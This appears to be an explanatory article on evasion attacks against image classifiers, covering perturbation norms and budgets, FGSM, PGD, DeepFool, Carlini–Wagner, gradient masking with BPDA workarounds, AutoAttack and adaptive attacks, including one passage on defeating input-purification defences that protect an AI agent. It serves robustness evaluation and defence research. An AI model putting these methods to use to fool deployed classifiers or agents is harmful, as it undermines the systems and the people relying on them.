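# Test-time evasion attacks on image classifiers, and why a model without adversarial hardening is open to more of them

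## What an evasion attack is and what its perturbation budget allows

An evasion attack changes an input to a machine-learning model after training so that the model misclassifies it. When the model is an image classifier, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives the example of a photograph that the network VGG-19 labels a robin with 98.23% confidence. Shifting each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255, in directions computed from the network itself, causes VGG-19 to put the photograph in another class. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

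Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace evasion attacks to studies of spam filters in the mid-2000s, which showed that slight edits to a message could get it past a linear classifier. They add that several recent surveys wrongly date the field from 2014, when deep networks for images turned out to have the same weakness. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes evasion from poisoning by when the attacker acts. A poisoner tampers with the data or the model during training, while an evader alters the inputs to the finished model.

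Developers can make a classifier harder to fool through adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples newly generated against the model as it learns. A hardened model is one that is robust to a stated class of attacks, usually because of adversarial training. A standard, or unhardened, model is one trained only on ordinary images.

### The classifier, its loss and its input gradient

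An image classifier is a function that takes an image x, written as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so x has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. Each entry runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A change of 8/255 on this scale is a change of eight levels on the original one.

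Training uses a measure of how wrong a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss. The classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If p is 0.98, the loss is about 0.02; if p is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. A loss below ln 2, roughly 0.69, means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction must be right. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, roughly 2.30, means that the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class has more, so the prediction must be wrong. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

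During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights to determine how to adjust them. The same calculation works with respect to the image when the weights are held fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image, the resulting input gradient consists of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value rises. An attacker who has these numbers knows which values to raise and which to lower.

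### Goals, knowledge and the allowed change

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker has no limits, because such an attacker could replace the whole image or tamper with the model's weights.

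*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the standard distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks. Let C(x) be the label that the classifier assigns to an image x, and let y be the correct label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ with C(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class chosen in advance. The targeted goal is harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls the two goals error-generic and error-specific, respectively. In some applications, only one kind of mistake matters. For example, a defender against malware worries about malicious files that pass as benign and may care little about benign files flagged as malicious.

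Attackers' knowledge of the model varies more than the terms "white-box" and "black-box" suggest. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST places a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, divide this knowledge more finely, listing separately the model's parameters, its architecture, the scores or bare labels it returns, the training data, other data from the same source, the training procedure and the defence. Under their ordering, two black-box attackers may start from quite different positions, because one who sees the scores can work out the label, while one who sees only the label cannot recover the scores.

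Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence on the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of it. The principle comes from cryptography, where designers assume that a system's design is public and only a small, replaceable key stays secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack within some limit also withstands the black-box attacks within that limit, but withstanding black-box attacks does not guarantee that it will withstand white-box ones.

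*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first released in 2013) defines the allowed change as a maximum distance between the original sample and the altered one. The distance represents the attacker's effort. A spammer, for example, can replace only so many words before the message no longer serves its purpose. Someone hiding malware in a PDF file can add content but cannot feasibly remove existing content, so the distance limit has to be supplemented with further rules.

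For images, the distance serves instead as a rough substitute for a human observer, chosen so that any picture within the limit should still have the same correct label. Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe all the usual measures as approximations of human perception, since nobody has a mathematical account of what people can tell apart. Some researchers prefer perceptual distances, computed from a network's internal features, but most work uses simpler measures of the pixel changes.

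### The attacker's problem and the four norms

Let δ be the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to the image. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖p is the size of the change under a chosen norm, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. The altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

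The problem has a twin, in which the attacker looks for the smallest δ that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖p over δ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

Carlini and colleagues give both as accepted ways to define robustness. The answer to the second problem is r(x), the distance from an image x to its nearest adversarial example, which is zero if the model already misclassifies x. A model resists every attack of size ε on x exactly when r(x) is larger than ε, so knowing r(x) for every test image would be enough to determine the model's robustness on those images at every budget.

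The minimum-distance attack stops just past the boundary between two classes. Biggio and colleagues noted that a defender could undo such attacks by moving the decision threshold slightly, so they instead had the attacker use the whole budget and aim for a confident mistake. For a large network, neither attack's optimization problem can be solved exactly in practice, so attackers rely on search algorithms, many of which follow the input gradient.

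Four norms are in common use, and a greyscale image of three pixels shows how they differ. Suppose the pixels are (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and the attacker adds δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey from which the original can't be recovered. The table compares the size of δ under each norm with that of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which is treated only as a list of numbers.

| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, −0.4, 0) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) |
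|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| L2 | Euclidean length, the root of the summed squares | 0.5 | about 0.52 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 3 |

The first change is larger than the second under the L∞ norm but smaller under the other three norms. This disagreement is harmless with three pixels, but it grows with the number of values in the image and is large enough to be misleading in real images.

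### Comparing an L∞ budget with an L2 budget

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust models and fixed two budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. An L2 budget of 1 is also common. Since 8/255 is about 0.031, the L2 budgets look many times larger.

An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes that an L2 budget of 0.5 or 1 does not, because small changes to many values add up to a large L2 length. An attacker who uses the full L∞ budget moves each of the image's 3,072 values by 8/255. The L2 length of that change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5 and also exceeds a budget of 1.

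But an L2 attacker can change a single colour value far more than an L∞ attacker can, because the L2 norm doesn't require the change to be spread out. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move one value by half its range, about 127 levels, if the rest of the image stays the same. With a budget of 1, the attacker can move one value from 0 to 255. Under the L∞ budget, no value can move by more than eight levels, however little the rest of the image changes.

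| Budget on a CIFAR-10 image | Most that one colour value can move | Movement of each value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| L2, 0.5 | 127.5 levels | 2.3 levels |
| L2, 1 | 255 levels | 4.6 levels |
| L1, 2000/255 | 255 levels | 0.65 levels |

So neither the L∞ budget of 8/255 nor the L2 budget of 0.5 allows every perturbation that the other allows. With the L∞ budget fixed at 8/255, the L2 set contains the L∞ set only once the L2 budget reaches 1.74, and it fits inside the L∞ set only if the L2 budget is 8/255 or less. Between those two values, each set includes perturbations that the other lacks, though the sets overlap. For example, an attacker who changes 254 of the 3,072 values by eight levels each stays just within both budgets.

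The L1 row comes from *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark of robustness against several attacks. Some of the models it ranks were trained against three sets together: L1 with a budget of 2000/255, L2 with 128/255 (about 0.5) and L∞ with 8/255. Training against only one set leaves out changes that the others allow. A full L∞ perturbation has an L1 size of about 96, far above the L1 budget of less than 8, while an L1 attacker can completely change several colour values, which the L∞ budget forbids.

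The L2 length that an L∞ budget allows also depends on image size. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Croce and colleagues use a smaller L∞ budget of 4/255. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these images, an image has 150,528 colour values, and changing each one by the full 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1.

In *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 hardened models with their standard counterparts, Bunzel (2026) calls an L2 budget of 0.5 a weaker threat than an L∞ budget of 8/255. The data fit this description if "weaker" means easier for networks to resist. CIFAR-10 models hardened for the L2 budget have on average 3.5 percentage points less clean accuracy than standard models of matching design, and models hardened for the L∞ budget have 7.6 points less. But a model hardened for the L∞ budget isn't necessarily safe from attacks within the L2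 budget, because the L2 budget allows some perturbations that the L∞ budget doesn't.

### Why a robustness figure needs its norm and its budget

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy more strictly, counting an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. This strict robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave the image unaltered.

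Evaluators cannot try every perturbation. For Lp budgets, calculating a model's robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which rules it out for models of any useful size. Evaluators instead run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors. Methods that prove robustness give a lower bound, which is often much too low.

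A model's accuracy under one attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy within the budget, and that bound can be loose. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one hardened CIFAR-10 model at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The model and budget stayed the same while the search for adversarial examples improved, so each lower figure was a better estimate of worst-case accuracy. Guo and colleagues describe the attack success rate, the percentage of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification. A higher rate means a less robust model, so readers also have to check whether a percentage is an accuracy or a success rate.

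Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy when the perturbation budget ε is 0, and it falls as ε grows. At a large enough ε, any model's robust accuracy must fall to the level of guessing or below. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image uniformly grey. An earlier paper had nonetheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, so the attack in that test must have been too weak to use what the budget allowed. To catch weak attacks like this, Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to plot attack success against budget and extend the plot until the attack succeeds every time.

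A percentage reported without ε could thus come from almost anywhere on that curve, and one reported without a norm could come from several different curves. In Bunzel's leaderboard averages, 98 CIFAR-10 models have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% at the L∞ budget of 8/255, and 20 models have a mean of 76.36% at the L2 budget of 0.5. Part of that 23-point gap comes from differences between the two groups of models. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer comparison, with networks of a single design under both budgets. Robust accuracy was 74.97% for L∞ and 86.06% for L2. The gap is still 11 points, and a reader who saw only the two percentages would think the second network was more robust.

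Robust accuracies measured under the same norm and budget may still not be comparable if the attack protocols differ. The most robust model in Bunzel's L∞ group has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy at the same budget for a network with no adversarial training. The two robust figures are probably not comparable, because the second network behaves randomly and was therefore evaluated with a version of the attack that averages over 20 random draws. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised models from their leaderboard because randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, and because the prediction for one image can vary from run to run, which changes what robust accuracy means. Tekeste and colleagues ask for both clean and robust accuracy under equal budgets, but a fair comparison also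 needs equally strong attacks.

The norm and the budget also determine what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to L2 changes of size up to 1.5. Adversarial examples with an L∞ size below 0.1 may show that the defence has little practical use, but they do not refute the claim, because it does not cover them. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, for instance, produces a change with an L2 size of about 5.5, well above the 1.5 limit.

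### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single formula. Write θ for the model's weights and S for the set of allowed perturbations, for example every δ whose L∞ size is at most 8/255. Adversarial training tries to solve:

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem described above. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it uses the worst version of each image that the attacker could find. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program attacks the current model, replaces the images with the resulting adversarial examples, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those examples. For the CIFAR-10 model, each attack took seven steps of two levels, within a total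 of eight. Danskin's theorem justifies the weight adjustment by showing that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks do not meet these conditions exactly, and the evidence that the method still works is experimental.

If the loss on an image is below ln 2 for every δ in S, no perturbation in S can make the model misclassify it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. This is much better than resistance to a list of known attacks, but training does not ensure that the condition holds for every image. Training reduces an average, so some images can stay vulnerable while the average looks good. The search for the worst δ is also approximate, so the true worst-case loss may be higher than the one found in training. On real photographs, the loss does not get close to zero. The model with the 45.8%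 accuracy reported above misclassified more than half of the test images under perturbations within its own budget. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

The formula guarantees nothing about perturbations outside S, because the calculation doesn't include them. In the same paper, a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 resisted attacks up to that size, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. The network did better against L2 attacks than its training would suggest, keeping quite good accuracy up to a size of 4.5. This is partly because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an L2 change of 4.5 spread evenly moves each pixel by about 0.16, which is within the L∞ budget used in training. An attacker can exceed that budget by concentrating the change on fewer pixels, and the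 result then depends on how well the attack searched.

### Cross-attack robustness and transfer

An attack can reach "more broadly" in two senses, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. Cross-attack robustness is how well a single model withstands many types of attack, such as when a network trained against L∞ changes of 8/255 is tested with L2 changes, rotations or a sticker. In transfer, the attacker makes an adversarial example on a source model and uses it against a target model, which may have a different design and different training data. Biggio and colleagues already considered an attacker who cannot see the target and so trains a surrogate, preferably on labels obtained by querying the target.

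A model that is easy to attack can still be a poor source of adversarial examples for attacking other models. Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 model with seven-step adversarial examples. Examples made on the model itself cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%, and examples made on a separately trained hardened copy cut it to 64.2%. Examples made on a copy with ordinary training cut it only to 86.0%. These results are for a hardened target, and a target with ordinary training might well have responded differently.

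On the first sense, Carlini and colleagues write that a model without robustness to small Lp-bounded changes will "almost certainly" lack it under more realistic threat models, but that robustness to such changes does not imply robustness beyond them. They offer this as a judgement and report no experiment to support it.

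## Attacks that use the model's gradient

Most white-box attacks follow the input gradient to an adversarial example. Researchers have improved them mainly by finding where earlier attacks failed. These improvements also matter to defenders, because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

An early method for deep networks used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm. It found adversarial examples reliably but was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

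x′ = x + ε · sign(g), where g is the input gradient at x

The attacker raises every colour value whose gradient is positive by the full budget ε and lowers every value whose gradient is negative by the same amount. This takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

The rule comes from treating the loss as linear near x. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, with one term for each colour value. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, and each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more.

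A small example shows why such a faint change can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier with two classes, A and B, multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts A if the score is positive. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can lower the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, by changing one value. A sign step changes all 3,072 values in the directions that lower the score, so the score falls by about 0.96.

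If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score (its standard deviation) is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The sign step has the same L∞ and L2 size as this random noise but moves the score about 55 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of colour values, 3,072, and would be about 388 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With weights of unequal size, the ratio is smaller. The sign step would change the label of an image with a score of 0.5, while random noise would need a fluctuation of almost 29 standard deviations to do so.

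Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast in trained networks. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST digits, FGSM caused a maxout network to misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, but this gave almost no protection. These networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%. However, that figure only measures resistance to a one-step attack, and networks trained this way can fail completely against an attack with more steps.

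Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude step as evidence that networks behave almost linearly around an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks that are linear within each of many small regions of the input space. An image and its FGSM example lay in different regions, and a line in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that the assumption is false. That may go too far, since neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slope, and the loss would then bend little even if the line crossed many of them. But the result shows that the gradient at the original image can stop being accurate before the end of the step.

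### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The basic iterative method does just this. In most of its experiments, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* set the step size to 0.15ε, and it allowed 20 steps in white-box tests. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, also starts from a random point within the budget:

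x₀ = x + a random perturbation from S

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) )

S is again the set of allowed perturbations, α is the step size, and gₜ is the input gradient at xₜ. Π is projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, projection is clipping. If the original colour value is 100 and the budget is eight levels, the allowed values are 92 to 108. A run that starts at 105 and goes up two levels per step reaches 107, then 109, which projection clips to 108. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and projection shrinks δ whenever its Euclidean length exceeds ε.

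The random start lets the attacker run the search several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but at nearly the same loss. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single FGSM step could not have found them.

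From this they conjectured that PGD is close to the best attack that uses only gradients, and that a network hardened against it should resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that much worse perturbations could exist in isolated spots that gradient methods rarely reach. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks hardened by adversarial training. For their CIFAR-10 network, the strongest standard test three years later gave a robust accuracy of 44.0%, only a few points below the original figures. For many other defences the conjecture failed badly, because PGD, as usually run, made poor use of the gradient.

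### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

With FGSM or PGD, an evaluator chooses a budget and learns whether the attack changes the label within it. Neither attack directly estimates r(x), the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack to measure that distance for large networks, and said that no effective method for doing so existed. The attack predates PGD's 2017 paper and solves the minimum-distance version of the attacker's problem.

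DeepFool replaces the network at each step with a linear approximation, for which the nearest boundary is easy to find. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the procedure. Let f₀ be the network's score for the original class and fₖ its score for another class k. Then:

1. For every other class k, compute wₖ, the gradient of fₖ minus the gradient of f₀. The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is |fₖ − f₀| / ‖wₖ‖₂.
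2. Choose the class with the smallest estimated distance.
3. Move the image by ( |fₖ − f₀| / ‖wₖ‖₂² ) · wₖ, which would land exactly on that boundary if the scores were linear.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new point.

In the two-class example, the score is linear, so one step is enough. An image with a score of 0.5 is 0.5 / (0.01 × √3,072), or about 0.90, from the boundary in the L2 norm. In the L∞ norm, the distance is 0.5 / (3,072 × 0.01), or about 0.016, which is a little over four levels. No attack within the common L2 budget of 0.5 can therefore change the image's classification, but an attack can change it using just over half of the common L∞ budget.

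A real network's decision boundaries are curved, and at each step DeepFool moves the image toward the boundary that is nearest under a linear approximation. The change it finds can be larger than necessary, so the size of that change is an upper bound on r(x). The attacker also can't choose which wrong class the image ends up in.

### Margin loss and a penalty: the Carlini–Wagner attack

A defence called defensive distillation appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In response, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

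Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explain why the older attacks failed. A network computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Distillation made the raw scores very large. If the correct class leads every other class by 200, the probability of an error is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero. A sign step works with a tiny gradient, but not with one that has been rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores before the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network assign their chosen wrong class to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

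The attack now known as Carlini–Wagner, or C&W, avoids the problem by working on the raw scores. Write z_y for the score of the correct class and zᵢ for the score of class i. The margin loss is:

margin(x) = (the largest zᵢ among the wrong classes) − z_y

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and it doesn't flatten out when the classifier is very confident. The attacker then solves:

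maximise margin(x + δ) − λ · ‖δ‖p over δ

The constant λ determines how heavily the attack penalizes a larger perturbation. If λ is too high, the optimization changes almost nothing and the label stays the same, while if it is too low, the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needs. The attacker therefore runs a binary search, raising λ after a success and lowering it after a failure, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked. Each value of λ requires a complete optimization, so the attack takes much more computation than DeepFool. However, it searches more carefully, and the attacker can aim for a chosen class by putting that class's score in the formula.

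### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation hid the gradient that led to adversarial examples but did not remove the examples themselves. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Almost everywhere, a tiny change in the input leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero. FGSM then returns the original photograph, and an evaluator who runs only FGSM will record a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy. Yet the defence may well have made the model more vulnerable, because rounding can enlarge a perturbation. A value of 100 rounds to 96 and a value of 108 rounds to 112, so a change of eight levels reaches the network as a change of 16.

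Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design inevitably masks the gradient, and grouped them by what causes the masking. Some contain an operation without a usable derivative, such as the rounding above. Others behave randomly, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Others run the image through a long chain of computations, where the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows uncontrollably.

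Each cause has its own countermeasure. For an operation without a usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model as it is to get its output, but replaces the operation with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence cleans up an image without changing it much, the substitute can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but good enough on average over many steps. For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the randomness, a technique called expectation over transformation. For a long chain of computations, the attacker rewrites the image in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

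Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018, whose papers all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model specified in each defence's paper. Four of the seven ended with a robust accuracy of 0%, and two others with 5% and 9%. For defences that could be combined with adversarial training, these figures are for the defence alone. The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training, and one of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept a robust accuracy of 47%.

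BPDA and averaging over random draws still work against recent systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences that take little computation and clean up images before an AI agent reads them, using pages from a web shop. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA to get through the compression, and to 12.1% when the attacker averaged over two draws of the noise. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but for each defence the ranges for the two attackers do not overlap.

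Evaluators can often detect masking without knowing its cause, because it produces results that should be impossible. Athalye and colleagues list several:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate, or an unlimited one doesn't bring it to 100%.

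They caution that the signs may not catch every case.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, evaluators needed to choose a suitable loss, step size and number of steps for every new defence, and many chose badly. Croce and Hein (2020) aimed to remove those choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and the habit of relying on PGD alone.

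Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, so that it searches widely at first and later refines the best point it has found. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range of a colour value, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. With 100 steps, the first checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41 and 57, and later ones are closer together. At each checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss changed over those steps. After halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

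Croce and Hein also designed a new loss, because even the margin loss depends on the scale of the scores. If a defender multiplies every score by 1,000, all the predictions stay the same, but the margin grows a thousandfold. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another difference between scores:

DLR(x) = margin(x) / (largest score − third-largest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is the correct one, the margin is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5.

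The new loss exposed far more false robustness than the other repair, APGD. Across 43 models hardened for L∞ budgets, the most consistently strong version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss. Switching to APGD with the same loss lowered this to 54.0%, and switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all of them:

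- **APGD with the cross-entropy loss**, run for 100 steps.
- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss**, run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB**, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, as DeepFool does, again with nine target classes.
- **Square Attack**, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses random search in place of gradients.

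The settings are the same for every model. Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models, at L∞ budgets of about 8/255, show why a single attack isn't enough. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
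| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the first model, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, as expected if its gradients are informative. The cross-entropy attack has little effect on the second model because the model's scores are so large that almost every entry of the gradient rounds to zero. On the fourth model, FAB has no effect, and the most effective attack is Square Attack, which needs no gradient. One of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs is that a gradient-free attack does better than gradient attacks.

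Across 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. In the exception, it came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the original paper had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. AutoAttack has since become the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable. The same paper tests a CIFAR-10 network with a recent add-on defence called FTA2C against both older attacks and AutoAttack. The network's accuracy is 60.4% under FGSM, 52.7% under PGD with 20 steps, 51.1% under PGD with 100 steps, 52.2% under C&W and 48.1% under AutoAttack.

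### Attacks designed for one defence

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test of a defence. An attacker who studies a particular defence can often do better with an attack designed for it, called an adaptive attack. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether these evaluations were reliable. They chose 13 defences from the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all 13. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of a comparable model without the defence. They sent their findings to the group behind each defence, and all but one, which did not respond, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

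The k-winners-take-all network in the table above was among the 13. In each layer, it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A slight change in the image changes which outputs it keeps, so the prediction changes abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to where the loss will rise. Its designers intended this, but an attacker can still find good perturbations by trying points and comparing the losses.

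Most of the failures had more ordinary causes. Researchers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss whose highest value didn't correspond to an adversarial example, so even a perfect search would have failed. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and usually took ordinary gradient steps on a better loss, aimed at the one or two components the defence depended on. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several defences, when combined with adversarial training, did worse than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is too weak to find real adversarial examples, the model never learns to resist them.

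No single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack's record partly supports this. It is very good at exposing defences that fail in familiar ways, but people have had to manually correct the leaderboard built on it.

### Where the CIFAR-10 record stands

For each model, RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model at the L∞ budget of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a very large network that its developers hardened using 300 million synthetic images.

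The model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on the list, 75.28%, ranks second. It is the same hardened network with an added component called MeanSparse, which replaces small variations in the network's internal features with their average. Wherever the component does so, its output is constant and its gradient is zero. When evaluators used BPDA to get around this mild gradient masking, robust accuracy dropped to 73.10%, below that of the network without the component. A larger correction affected a network that includes a differential-equation component. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples made on the hardened network from which its developers had built it lowered the figure to 64.20%.

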